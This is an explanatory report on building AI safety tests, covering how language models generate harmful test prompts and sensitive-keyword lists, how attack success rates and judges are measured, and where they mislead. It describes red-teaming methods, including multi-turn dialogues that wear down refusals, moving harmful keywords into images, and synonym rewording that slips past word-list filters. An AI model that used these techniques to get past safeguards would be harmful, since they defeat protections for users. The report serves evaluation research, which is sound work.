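# Using language models to write harmful test prompts and sensitive-keyword lists for AI safety tests

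## What is a red-teaming dataset, and why have a language model write it?

Red teaming means testing a system by deliberately trying to make it fail, as an adversary would. The practice began in military war games, where a "red team" played the enemy and looked for weaknesses in the plan, and security engineers later adopted it to test computer networks. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now use it to find out whether a model will help with things it should refuse, such as fraud or violence. Some of this work is done live by a person who types prompts and reads the model's replies. Much of it uses a red-teaming dataset, a stored collection of prompts meant to draw harmful output from a model. A tester sends the whole collection to one model, counts the bad answers, and can later repeat the test on another model.

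Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* that such a dataset also determines what counts as harm. If no prompt touches on fraud against recent migrants, for example, a model can do badly on that subject and still get a perfect score. Whoever writes the prompts therefore has considerable influence over what "safe" means in the result. People wrote the prompts at first, but increasingly other language models do.

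### The parts of a safety test

A tester starts from a harm taxonomy, the list of harm categories that the dataset should cover. One category might be fraud, with investment scams and bank impersonation beneath it. A person or a language model then writes prompts for each category, and a language model used this way is called the generator. One fraud prompt might ask for a message that looks like a bank's and gets the reader to give up a password. The tester sends this prompt to the target model, the one under test, and a judge assesses the reply. The judge can be a person, a classifier (a program that sorts text into classes) or another language model. If the target model declines to write the message, its reply is called a refusal and counts as safe. If it writes the message, the judge marks the reply harmful.

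A model could pass any test made up only of harmful prompts by refusing everything. In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) noted that an earlier generation of chatbots could avoid giving offence by dodging on every turn, but people would not want to talk to them. Testers now use the term over-refusal for refusing a harmless request because it looks harmful. For example, a pensioner who asks how to recognise a fake message from her bank uses many of the same words as a fraudster, but the model should still help her. Harmful prompts cannot reveal over-refusal, so the tester also needs a set of harmless ones.

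*SimpleSafetyTests* (Vidgen, Scherrer and colleagues, 2023) is a small test with nearly all of these parts. The researchers wrote 100 prompts by hand, 20 for each of five harm areas, including scams and fraud. Half are requests for information or advice and half are orders. The researchers tested 15 models on the prompts, once as written and once with a short instruction in front telling the model to be careful and avoid harmful content. Three trained annotators labelled all 3,000 responses. Fraud had the highest share of unsafe responses of the five areas, at 25%, compared with 18% for suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. The added instruction cut the unsafe share across all areas from 25% to 16%. Vidgen and colleagues acknowledge that it may also have made the models refuse more harmless requests, but they had no harmless prompts to check this with.

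### The attack success rate

The usual score is the attack success rate, or ASR:

ASR = number of harmful responses ÷ number of prompts

Suppose a tester sends 2,000 fraud prompts to a model and the judge marks 150 of the responses harmful. The attack success rate (ASR) is 150 ÷ 2,000, or 7.5%. Another 2,000 prompts of the same kind would give a slightly different figure, so the score needs a margin of error. For a proportion p measured on n prompts, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). Here that is √(0.075 × 0.925 / 2,000), or about 0.0059. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of about 1.2 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6.3% to 8.7%.

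This holds only if the prompts are independent of one another, which a generator doesn't guarantee. If the 2,000 prompts were really 200 requests, each worded ten ways, and the target model treated all ten wordings alike, the tester would have 200 independent observations instead of 2,000, and the interval would widen to about 4–11%.

Small datasets have wide intervals even when every prompt is different. With 20 fraud prompts, each response changes the unsafe rate by five percentage points. Mistral 7B, a small open model, gave unsafe responses to 65% of the fraud prompts in SimpleSafetyTests when it had no safety instruction, and the same formula gives an interval of 44% to 86%. Two of the 15 models gave no unsafe responses to the 100 prompts. The formula fails in that case because it gives an interval zero points wide. A rough upper limit is instead three divided by the number of prompts,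 so the underlying rate could still be as high as 3%. Vidgen and colleagues similarly note that a clean score means the test found no risk, and there may be other risks it could not find.

In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) and found that 166 of them, or 79%, rely mainly or wholly on pass-or-fail proportions such as the ASR, typically with no uncertainty interval. They also recommend calling these figures observed frequencies rather than probabilities. That seems right, because the 7.5% describes 2,000 particular prompts. The chance that a real user gets help with fraud depends on how often people ask and how they word their requests, and the formula includes neither.

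### When people wrote the prompts

Xu and colleagues at Facebook built one of the first large red-teaming datasets, Bot-Adversarial Dialogue. They asked crowdworkers to chat with a bot for 14 turns, try to goad it into saying something unsafe, and label each of its replies. Three other annotators then checked the labels. The dataset contains 5,784 conversations, with 78,874 utterances from people and bots combined. About 40% of the utterances were offensive, and people wrote two-thirds of those, often because insulting a bot was a good way to get an insult back.

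Two years later, the AI company Anthropic did something similar on a larger scale. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) recruited 324 US crowdworkers, who made 38,961 attempts to get a model to behave badly. Most conversations lasted one to four turns. At each turn, the worker saw two possible responses and picked the more harmful one. After the conversation, the worker rated the whole attempt from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful).

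The researchers chose not to define "harmful", and the ratings were inconsistent as a result. Three reviewers reread a sample of 1,000 conversations. Even when the question was reduced to yes or no, agreement among them and the original worker was 0.49 on Fleiss's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The annotators of SimpleSafetyTests, who had written guidelines and much more clear-cut prompts, reached 0.83. An ASR has the same uncertainty because its numerator depends on the judge's decisions.

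Using crowdworkers was also expensive. Ganguli and colleagues estimated that they paid the crowdworkers at least $60,000 and that the full cost, including engineers' time and computing, was at least ten times that. That is about $1.50 per conversation in pay and more than $15 in total, for a test that may need to be repeated whenever the models or the concerns about them change.

The paid workers' coverage was also uneven. About 50 of them produced about 80% of the attempts. Some reused a template sentence and changed only the group of people it named, which made sense for workers paid by the task. No attempt targeted the models' ability to write computer code, although the models had been trained on code. The researchers did not know whether the workers had the expertise to tell a dangerous answer about weapons or drugs from a useless one. The work also involved writing and reading disturbing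 material, so the researchers had to add warnings and ways to opt out.

Using a language model to write the prompts could ease most of these problems. Ganguli and colleagues said manual red teaming was expensive and might be slow at scale, and pointed to a paper by Ethan Perez and colleagues, also from 2022. That paper was the first large demonstration that a language model could write the attacks, and it used the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue data to get started. Generating prompts at large scale is now routine. *SafetyFlow* (2025) describes a system of AI agents that produced 23,446 safety prompts and a harm taxonomy of 7 broad dimensions, divided into 51 categories and 265 subcategories, though some of the categories overlap.

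Models are also easier to direct than a crowd of human writers. A tester who notices that no prompts involve code can add a category for it and have prompts the same day. Fresh prompts are useful too because a published dataset can leak into the training data of later models, which will then have been trained on the test questions. Of the benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 89% use fixed data.

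Using a language model also has drawbacks. A taxonomy covers only the topics its author thought of. When Ganguli and colleagues had reviewers sort a sample of the crowdworkers' attempts into 20 topics, "Other" was a common choice, and a generator working from such a list would not have been asked for those attempts. Vidgen and colleagues liked the idea of using language models to produce variations on their prompts, but warned that relying on a single model, or on one of the models under test, could bias the results. Language models can also fall back on lazy templates, as people do.

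### How much of the data do models write?

The best available count, now two years old, comes from *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2025), which reviewed 144 open text datasets for evaluating or improving the safety of language models, all published by 17 December 2024. Of the 102 released from 2023 onwards, 21 (20.6%) consist entirely of prompts or multiple-choice questions written by language models, most commonly a version of GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. Of all 144 datasets, 70 were written by hand, usually by the researchers who published them. Another 26 came from templates, which are human-written sentences with slots for a program to fill.

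The one-in-five figure probably understates how much model-written text is in use. It excludes hybrid datasets, in which people write a few prompts and a model generates more from them. For one of these, Llama-70b-chat, an open model from Meta, expanded a small set of expert-written requests about cyberattacks into 1,000 prompts. In addition, 34 of the 59 datasets from 2024 took some or all of their entries from older ones, so model-written prompts can end up in collections that nobody would label as model-written. On the other hand, the 144 datasets include 33 tests of social bias and 23 of moral and social values, most of which are not red teaming in the ordinary sense. The count also omits datasets that companies keep private. The share among red-teaming datasets alone could therefore be some way above or below 20%.

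Later surveys do not give an updated share of model-written datasets. The online version of the list, *A Living Catalogue of Open Datasets for LLM Safety* (Röttger, 2025), had grown to 149 datasets by 4 April 2025. It labels entries as human-written, machine-written or hybrid, but does not give a new total for each kind. *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues, 2026) reviews 43 papers and describes model-written prompts as one source of data alongside translation, manual writing and text collected from the web. Dataset builders then filter the model-written prompts, proofread them or adapt them to local conditions. Generators have become far more capable since GPT-3.5, so the share today is likely higher than one in five, but these surveys do not show by how much.

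### Plain requests and disguised ones

People use "red teaming" for two different jobs. One is writing a plain harmful request, such as the one for the fake bank message. The other is disguising a request so that it gets past a model's safeguards, which practitioners call jailbreaking. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2024) describe these as successive steps in *Attacks, Defenses and Evaluations for LLM Conversation Safety*. Someone first writes the raw request, which may then be disguised before it goes to the target model. Röttger and colleagues counted 13 datasets of disguised requests published since August 2023, and distinguished them from the majority, which use simpler and more natural prompts.

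Disguising a prompt changes what the ASR measures. A high score may reflect an effective disguise as much as a weakness in the model, and a low one may only mean that the disguise was poor or outdated. Plain requests avoid this problem, but Dong and colleagues regard them as ineffective against models with built-in safeguards, so a well-trained model may score close to zero, which makes it hard to compare with other models. Vidgen and colleagues defend plain requests as a first check, arguing that a model that fails on a blunt request will probably fail on a subtle one too. The rest of this report covers plain requests, which disguised tests also need as a starting point.

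## How does a language model turn a list of harms into test prompts?

In the simplest method, a tester names a harm, such as bank fraud, asks a generator for fifty requests that a safe model should refuse, and repeats this for each harm on the list. Building a published dataset also involves deciding how finely to divide the harms and what form the prompts should take, removing duplicates, and reviewing and labeling the remaining prompts. A choice at one of these steps, or the choice of judge, can change the attack success rate (ASR) more than switching target models.

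Zhu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMT*, used language models at several of these steps, so their dataset is a good example to follow from start to finish. They wanted to know whether models that accept images and text become less safe as a conversation goes on. The dataset has 2,000 harmful prompts, each with an image, and 8,000 dialogues that build up to those prompts over several turns.

### Choosing the harms

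SafeMT covers 17 scenarios based on the usage policies of OpenAI and Google. Most are familiar harms such as fraud, malware and hate speech. It also covers health, legal and financial advice, where a model may answer if it warns the user that it isn't professionally qualified.

Including these scenarios had a large effect. All 17 target models had an ASR above 65% on financial advice, but none had an ASR above 58% across all scenarios, so leaving out financial advice would have lowered every model's score. One published example ends with a question about how a fictional character could manage a sudden windfall. A helpful answer is hardly dangerous, but it counts as unsafe if the warning is missing.

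The number of prompts in each category matters too, because the overall ASR is a weighted average:

overall ASR = sum over categories of (prompts in category ÷ all prompts) × (ASR in category)

Suppose a model fails on 5% of violence prompts and 70% of financial-advice prompts. Its overall attack success rate (ASR) is 37.5% if the test has equal numbers of each, but 11.5% if it has nine violence prompts for every financial-advice prompt, even though the model behaves the same way in both cases.

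A more detailed taxonomy can also produce harder prompts. In *NodeSyn*, Rashid, Yang and colleagues (2026) built three-level taxonomies of medical advice and self-harm. They generated one set of prompts from the top two levels and another from all three, and four mainstream models failed significantly more often on the more detailed set. The models failed on that set at least as often as on human-written test sets, and up to five times as often. This is probably because a narrow topic leads the generator to write about a specific situation, when it might otherwise have used the first one that came up.

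The third level was also the hardest to get right. Reviewers agreed on at least 90% of the top two levels but often disagreed about the third. The researchers therefore trained a model further on 2,576 examples from experts and had it write the third level. Reviewers judged 88% of its output accurate, compared with 60% for the same model without the extra training.

### Writing the prompts

Zhu and colleagues used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, to write SafeMT's new prompts. They gave it one scenario at a time and told it how many prompts to write. They asked it to cover different subtypes of the harm, make the requests challenging, and word them as real users might. In the same request, they asked for the sensitive keywords in each prompt, which they later used to search for matching images.

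The other prompts came from four existing datasets of harmful requests with images. The researchers kept those that three small open models had "intercepted", which presumably means refused. That filter could make similar models look safer than they are. The researchers don't report how many of the 2,000 prompts Claude wrote, so a reader can't tell how much a result depends on new prompts and how much on public ones, which a target model might have seen in training.

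### Setting the form and length

The simplest test prompt is a single question, but Zhu and colleagues also turned each of their 2,000 prompts into four dialogues, with two, four, six and eight turns. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote both sides of the dialogues. Each dialogue ends with a version of the harmful question that refers back to earlier turns.

Because of their own safety training, the generator models sometimes wrote a refusal or a mention of safety policy into the assistant's half of the dialogue. Such a refusal can make the target model more likely to refuse too, so the researchers edited these passages by hand, which they describe as labour-intensive.

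The table gives the ASR of four of the 17 target models at each length.

| Target model | Single prompt | 2 turns | 4 turns | 6 turns | 8 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.4% | 35.8% | 46.8% | 49.3% | 50.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 17.5% | 32.2% | 33.9% | 36.0% | 42.8% |
| Llama 3.2 90B Vision | 10.7% | 19.1% | 30.2% | 35.3% | 42.2% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 41.4% | 42.4% | 54.1% | 51.5% | 54.2% |

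All 17 models did worse over eight turns than on single prompts. GPT-4o's ASR rose by 35 percentage points, while the best and worst models over eight turns differed by only 15 points. Anyone comparing ASRs from two datasets therefore needs to know the form of the prompts as well as their subject.

Length is probably only part of the explanation, because the dialogues also disguise the request. More than half of GPT-4o's increase came between the single prompt and the two-turn dialogue, where the disguise first appears. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash were also both generators and target models, so they were tested partly on conversations they had written. Vidgen and colleagues had warned that this kind of overlap could bias the results. Zhu and colleagues do not break down the scores by which model wrote the dialogue, so the direction of any bias is unknown.

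### Removing duplicates

A program can easily find two identical prompts. Near-duplicates, which are prompts so similar that they test the same thing, are harder to find because they may share few words. The usual method is to convert each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The program then measures how closely two lists a and b point in the same direction:

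cosine similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

A value of 1 means the directions are identical. *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) removed prompts whose similarity to another prompt was above 0.95. This high threshold catches only close paraphrases. A lower one would catch more paraphrases, but would also discard some different requests about the same subject. Zhu and colleagues report that they filtered out duplicates, but give no threshold.

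Duplicates can raise or lower the ASR because they give extra weight to whichever requests the generator repeated. They also make the result look more precise than it is, as in the earlier example of 2,000 fraud prompts that contained only 200 distinct requests.

### Reviewing and labelling

Zhu and colleagues checked the harmful prompts by hand to see whether they carried a real risk. They also checked a random sample of 800 of the 8,000 dialogues, 200 of each length. Reviewers looked at whether each dialogue was coherent, referred correctly to its image and still contained the potential harm. They found 84.6% of the sample reasonable.

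That leaves 15.4% with some fault, or about 1,230 dialogues if the sample is representative. The margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points, so the number could be roughly 1,030 to 1,430. Checking a sample estimates the fault rate but doesn't fix or remove faulty dialogues outside it.

Faulty dialogues probably lower the ASR, because a target model has little chance to do harm if the harmful question has dropped out of the conversation. If 15.4% of the eight-turn dialogues were faulty and, in the extreme case, all of those got safe replies, GPT-4o's ASR on the sound ones would be 50.8% ÷ 0.846, or about 60%. The true figure is probably between 50.8% and 60%.

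Each prompt also needs labels. The most basic is its harm category, which lets a tester calculate a separate ASR for fraud or violence. Another is whether the model should refuse the prompt, which people can disagree about. Deniz and colleagues had two annotators label 200 of their safety prompts as safe, unsafe or borderline, and the annotators agreed on 93.5%. They mostly disagreed over whether a prompt was borderline or unsafe, such as a request for a phishing email that the user says is for security training. Agreement rises to 97.5% if borderline prompts count as ones to refuse. How a tester counts borderline prompts matters most for a cautious model, because its few "failures" may all be on such prompts.

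### Running the models and judging the replies

Zhu and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to zero when they sent each prompt to the target models. This makes the results easier to reproduce, but the test covers only each model's most likely reply. A real user can ask again and may get a different one.

GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, judged the replies using different instructions for different scenarios. For health, legal and financial advice, a reply was safe if it refused or included a warning. For politics, the reply had to avoid giving advice or taking sides. For most other scenarios, the judge checked for content such as instructions for illegal acts, private information or approval of harm.

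The researchers labelled 150 replies from each of the 17 models themselves, 2,550 in all, and the judge agreed with 89% of their labels. How much the remaining 11% matters depends on the score. Suppose the judge is right with probability a, whether the reply is safe or unsafe, and the true ASR is p. Then:

measured ASR = a × p + (1 − a) × (1 − p)

and therefore:

p = (measured ASR − (1 − a)) ÷ (2a − 1)

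With a = 0.89, GPT-4o's measured attack success rate (ASR) of 15.4% on single prompts corresponds to a true rate of 5.6%. Its eight-turn ASR barely changes, from 50.8% to 51%. When most replies are safe, wrongly flagging even a small share of them can produce more false alarms than there are real failures.

This is only an illustration, because the judge's mistakes may not be evenly split. They can't be for every model, since the formula turns Llama 3.2 90B's measured ASR of 10.7% on single prompts into a negative number. If the judge misses harmful replies more often than it flags safe ones, the true rates could be higher than the measured ones. To correct the scores, a tester would need both error rates for each model.

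An error rate of around 10% may be fairly typical. Rashid and colleagues, who also used a language model as judge, checked 700 of its ratings and found 60 mistakes (8.6%).

Switching judges can have a much larger effect. Deniz and colleagues used two judges to rate the same replies from 20 models. Their main judge, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, rated 24.9% of replies unsafe on average, while Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier from Meta, rated 4.0% unsafe. Llama Guard 4 is more lenient in general, and it has no category for some of the harms in the test, such as manipulation and harassment.

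The two judges still ranked the models in much the same order. Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.865. The ranking therefore seems more trustworthy than the rates. Another reason to be cautious about the rates is that Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, is safe on 85.5% of prompts in the main ranking but 13.5% in the comparison of judges, even though the same judge supposedly scored both. Deniz and colleagues do not explain the difference.

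Even with every reply judged, a tester has to decide how to combine the results. Zhu and colleagues propose a Safety Index, which runs from 0 to 1, with higher meaning safer. In simplified form:

Safety Index = (1 − weighted average ASR) × (1 − inconsistency)

The weights shrink exponentially as dialogues get longer, so the single prompt counts for more than half of the average. The second factor lowers the score of a model that replies harmfully to a request at one length and safely at another. GPT-4o scores as slightly safer on this index than Gemini 2.0 Flash (0.622 against 0.604), even though Gemini had the lower ASR at all four dialogue lengths. A tester who cared mainly about long conversations would rank Gemini first.

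### Where the variety comes from

A generator asked repeatedly for fraud prompts tends to return to the same few frauds, a problem researchers call mode collapse. In SafeMT, Zhu and colleagues asked Claude for variety and added prompts from older datasets. Other researchers change the generator's input for each request, using quite different methods.

**Combining lists.** In *AART*, Radharapu, Robinson and colleagues (2023) had a language model write lists of harmful activities, kinds of text and regions of the world. For each activity, a program twice picked three kinds of text and three regions at random and asked the generator for prompts that fit them. One combination might be insurance fraud, a video script and North America. The generator also recorded the region and kind of text for each prompt, so the prompts needed no separate labelling for these. This produced 3,269 prompts.

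In normal use, a developer would edit the lists before generating prompts. Radharapu and colleagues used unedited lists for their demonstration, and the list of about 70 dangerous activities shows why editing matters. It includes circuses, horse racing and landfills, and has separate entries for "kidnapping" and "kidnappings".

Their main evidence is a count of how often words from the lists appear in the prompts. There were 41 mentions of a listed region per 100 prompts, compared with 1.6 in Anthropic's crowdworker data. This comparison is weak because nobody had asked Anthropic's workers to write about regions. A fairer one uses the same generator with simpler requests and no lists. Those prompts mentioned no regions, and they had 21 mentions of listed activities per 100 prompts, compared with 38 when the generator used the lists. The lists clearly steer the generator, though this is unsurprising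 for a model that was told to mention a region.

The researchers also read 120 of the prompts and considered 92.5% good enough for testing. Coverage was still uneven. Five regions made up 53.4% of regional mentions, and many prompts opened with the same phrase. This evaluation measures what the prompts are about, not whether they make target models fail more often.

In *SAGE-RT*, Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2024) criticise AART's prompts as repetitive and lacking in nuance. They started from an existing taxonomy with 32 subcategories and had a model divide these into 320 narrower topics. A second model then wrote blog posts, articles, book summaries and social media posts about each topic, and a model extracted prompts from these texts. The idea is that a long article about a fraud will mention steps and circumstances that no list contains, such as how the fraudster finds victims or moves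 the money, and each of these can become a prompt.

Most models would refuse to write the articles. Kumar and colleagues used a helpful-only model, which is not trained to refuse harmful requests, after two similar models refused many of the tasks.

This approach produces many prompts quickly. A single pass over 320 topics, with four kinds of text per topic, five texts of each kind and nine types of prompt per text, would give 57,600 prompts. The published collection has 51,000 prompts with responses and, by the researchers' count, covers more than 1,500 topics.

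Kumar and colleagues report an ASR of 100% for GPT-4o across the subcategories, but unlike the usual ASR, their measure counts a whole subcategory as failed once a single prompt in it succeeds. If a subcategory has 100 prompts and a model fails on each independently with a probability of 5%, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. A model with a usual ASR of 5% would therefore score close to 100% on this measure.

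The result also depends on how finely the taxonomy divides the harms. The lowest scores among the tested models were about 27 of 32 subcategories (84%) and about 58 of 279 narrower topics (21%). Some prompts also disguise the request, which makes it even harder to tell how much the long texts contributed. A follow-up study, *Efficacy of the SAGE-RT Dataset for Model Safety Alignment*, found the data useful for training safer models, but that doesn't show that the data makes a good test.

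For SSP-Bench, Deniz and colleagues gave the generator seed prompts (existing prompts to vary or imitate) and reports from a public database of AI incidents, then asked it to write new requests about the same kinds of harm. In one of these incidents, criminals used fake audio of a chief executive to get $243,000 out of a British energy company.

Generation ran for eight rounds. After each round, three small models answered the new prompts, and if the prompts were too easy, the generator was instructed to write harder ones. After filtering, 4,656 candidates remained. A larger group of models then answered them all, and a program selected 1,768 for the final test, 830 based on incidents and 938 reworded variants.

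The program gave the most weight to prompts on which the models disagreed. If a share p of the models handles a prompt safely, the prompt's value for telling models apart is p × (1 − p). This is highest, at 0.25, when half of the models pass, and zero when all pass or all fail. This selection makes models easier to compare, but the ASR is then measured on prompts picked partly for their difficulty.

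There is good evidence that the selection works. The gap between the safest and least safe models was 47.7 percentage points on the selected prompts, compared with 14.1 on an older collection of tests. Three separate runs of the whole process ranked the models very similarly (average Kendall's τ of about 0.93). The selected prompts also scored higher than random selections from the same candidates on a combined measure of ranking stability and separation between models (0.954 against 0.896).

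None of this shows that the incident reports help, because Deniz and colleagues did not build a version without them. Their closest test compared the two halves of the final set, the incident-based prompts and the reworded variants. Model rankings from the incident-based prompts had a Kendall's τ of 0.732 with rankings from older refusal tests, compared with 0.735 for the reworded variants. On that evidence, basing a prompt on a real incident makes little difference to how models rank, although some of the reworded variants may be derived from incident-based prompts.

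## What are sensitive-keyword lists for, and how are they made?

A sensitive keyword is a word or phrase that expresses the harmful or restricted content of a prompt. In a request for a fake bank message, it might be the name of the scam. A keyword library is a maintained list of such words, which developers use to filter training data, users' prompts or a model's replies. China's national standard for generative AI sets a minimum size for such a library.

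Safety testers also use keywords, which a language model can supply in two ways. It can write test prompts and then pick out the words that make them harmful, or it can list harmful concepts and then write prompts about each one. The first method limits the list to words the model happened to use, while the second produces no prompts for harms missing from the list.

### Writing the prompts first

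Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) built *MM-SafetyBench*, a test for models that read images as well as text. It covers 13 scenarios, including fraud, malware and financial advice, and they made it in four steps.

The researchers had GPT-4 write questions for each scenario in batches of 50. They removed questions that repeated earlier ones, had GPT-4 answer the rest, and discarded any that it answered precisely. This removes harmless questions, but also harmful ones that GPT-4 failed to refuse, so the test may be missing the harms that GPT-4 was worst at recognising.

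Next, GPT-4 picked out the key phrase in each question. In scenarios such as fraud, the phrase itself is harmful. In the two political scenarios, it is a political topic. In the legal, financial and health scenarios, it is usually harmless, and the risk comes from the advice.

The researchers then made three images for each phrase: a picture of its subject made with the image generator Stable Diffusion, the phrase itself in black letters on a white background, and a combination of the two. Finally, they reworded the question to refer to the image instead of containing the phrase.

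Testers isolate the key phrase so that they can move it from the text into an image. If a question about fake bank messages still contains the phrase, a model can recognise the request and refuse it without looking at the image. When the phrase appears only in the image, the model has to read the image to know what the user wants. The tester therefore needs to know exactly which words to move, because any harmful words left in the text still reveal the request, and removing too many stops the question making sense.

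The test has 1,680 questions with three images each, or 5,040 samples. Scenarios range from 44 questions for malware to 167 for financial advice. The three samples for each question are variations on one request, so the margin of error should be based on a sample size closer to 1,680 than 5,040.

Moving the phrase into the image had a large effect on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open model. The attack success rate (ASR) on fraud rose from 9% with text alone to 73% when the image showed the phrase in writing. On financial advice, it was already 92% with text alone and rose to 99%. Across all scenarios, the written phrase raised the average from 41% to 72%, while the generated picture alone raised it to 45%.

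A model can get a low ASR on this test without being cautious. Some models misread the image or described it instead of answering, and these replies counted as safe. Liu and colleagues therefore also measured how often each model refused. A model that has a low ASR but rarely refuses has probably misunderstood the questions.

SafeMT also takes its keywords from its prompts, but its generator supplied both in the same reply. In both cases, the generator determines which words come up and how often. In MM-SafetyBench's fraud and privacy scenarios, some keywords recurred much more than others.

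### Starting from a list of concepts

Liu, Khakzar and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Guard*, worked in the opposite order. Some image generators block any prompt that contains a forbidden word, but users can get around such a list by rephrasing. The researchers were therefore building a filter for image generators that was meant to recognise a forbidden concept in other words.

The researchers started with 723 harmful concepts. A list like this can come from a language model or from existing lists of forbidden words. Mixtral 8x7B, an open model, then wrote image prompts around each concept and rewrote each prompt to remove the harm but keep everything else. In one example, a sentence about a man being murdered becomes one about a man being kissed. The researchers also made a version of each harmful prompt with a synonym in place of the concept, and another with the concept disguised. The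 dataset has 56,526 original prompts, about 78 per concept, and three variants of each, for a total of 226,104 prompts.

The Latent Guard filter turns the prompt and each concept on the list into embeddings, which are lists of numbers. Training moves a harmful prompt's embedding closer to that of its concept and further from those of safe prompts. The filter blocks a new prompt if its embedding is close enough to that of any concept on the list. A developer can add a concept to the list without retraining the filter.

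The table compares Latent Guard with a program that only looks for the listed words. Half of the prompts in each test are safe, so guessing would score about 50%.

| Harmful prompts in the test | Word list | Latent Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts used in training, named directly | 80.5% | 86.8% |
| Concepts used in training, replaced by synonyms | 54.9% | 82.8% |
| New concepts, named directly | 89.5% | 86.7% |
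| New concepts, replaced by synonyms | 48.2% | 82.4% |

Nearly all the gain is on synonyms. When a prompt names a new concept directly, the plain word list is simpler and slightly better. The word list's 48.2% on synonyms is worse than guessing, which means it flagged a larger share of the safe prompts than of the harmful ones.

Leaving the safe versions of the prompts out of training lowered the filter's score on synonyms of the training concepts from 0.914 to 0.607. This score is the chance that the filter rates a random harmful prompt as more suspicious than a random safe one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Training only on harmful sentences gives the filter little information about which part of them is harmful.

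Latent Guard can recognise new wordings of a listed concept, but it is still less accurate when concepts are missing from the list. On Unsafe Diffusion, an existing set of image prompts, its accuracy was 79.4% with all 578 training concepts, 60.0% with half of them and 54.8% with a tenth.

A test set built from a list has the same limit, but the tester can see in advance what it covers, choose how many prompts each concept gets, and label every prompt automatically.

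### Sorting prompts by difficulty

Keywords can also separate easy test prompts from hard ones. Chen, Ning and colleagues (2024) did this in *RMCBench* for requests to write malicious code. They collected 392 repositories from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and had GPT-3.5 describe what the code did. Two researchers checked the descriptions and removed duplicates. From the remaining descriptions, the team drew up a list of 83 keywords that name types of malicious software or describe malicious acts.

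The result was 182 plain requests, of which 80 contain a keyword (level 1) and 102 only describe what the code should do (level 2). On average, the 11 models tested refused 60.8% of level 1 requests and 28.4% of level 2 requests. GPT-4 refused 75% and 35%, respectively. That 40-point difference has a margin of error of about 13 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

Chen and colleagues conclude that models are worse at resisting requests when a description replaces the keyword. This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the keyword. The researchers kept only one description of each malicious function, so the two levels ask for different programs, and some level 2 requests may be less clearly harmful. For example, code that sends heavy traffic to a server can be used to attack the server or to test how much traffic it can handle. A fairer test would word each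 request both ways, as Latent Guard does with its synonym versions.

The models are from 2022 to 2024, so the refusal rates are weak evidence about current ones. The sorting method is still useful because the mix of levels affects the overall score just as the mix of harm categories does. If models refuse partly because of the keywords, a test full of them may be easier for models to handle than real misuse.

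### Scoring replies by keyword

Another kind of keyword list, used to judge the target model's replies, contains phrases that signal refusal, such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot". A program searches each reply for these phrases and counts the reply as harmful if it finds none. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) describes this method as common in early studies and as a weak measure of whether a model complied.

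Some researchers still judge replies by matching them against a list of phrases because this is free and takes almost no time. It also always gives the same result for the same reply. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) uses a list of 30 phrases as its main judge for about 215,000 replies and also reports results from a language model as a second judge.

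A keyword judge produces a false positive when it counts a safe reply as harmful. *REFLECTOR* (2026) gives the example of a model that declines by saying it thinks the act is illegal, without using any of the listed phrases. A reply of meaningless symbols also counts as harmful.

A false negative is a harmful reply that the judge counts as safe. This can happen when a model apologises and then helps anyway, or when the keyword list contains ordinary phrases that also appear in harmful replies. The list in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) includes "As an", presumably to catch replies that begin "As an AI", but a harmful reply could easily contain a sentence that begins "As an alternative".

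Together, the two kinds of error can badly distort the ASR. Suppose a keyword judge counts 50% of the safe replies as harmful and misses 10% of the harmful ones. If p is the true ASR, then:

measured ASR = p × (1 − 0.1) + (1 − p) × 0.5

A model with a true ASR of 10% would get a measured ASR of 54%, and one with a true ASR of 50% would get 70%. The judge would greatly overstate the safer model's ASR and shrink the gap from 40 points to 16. These error rates are invented for the example, but real keyword judges can be unreliable. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a doctoral thesis, a keyword judge agreed with the reference labels on only 56.0% of the test set, which included 100 harmless examples.

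Language models aren't always reliable judges. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) tested three small open models on 596 replies and found that they caught between 6% and 65% of the harmful ones. A model's own safety training may also make it refuse to judge a reply. For this reason, *Think Before Refusal* (2025) uses a list of refusal phrases and then has people check the results.

The two kinds of judge also make different mistakes. *INSEP* (2026) compares them on two systems' replies to 500 harmful prompts. The judges agreed on 88% of the first system's replies and 65% of the second's. For the first system, the researchers read the roughly 60 replies on which the judges disagreed and found that the language-model judge was wrong about 37 of them. In one case, it recorded a refusal although the reply gave a short warning and then instructions for a petty theft. For the second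 system, the keyword judge missed evasive replies that contained no refusal phrase.

Running both judges and reading the replies they disagree on therefore seems a sensible compromise for a tester who can't read every reply. It won't catch replies that both judges get wrong, and the INSEP comparison counted those shared judgments as correct.

### What a list of words misses

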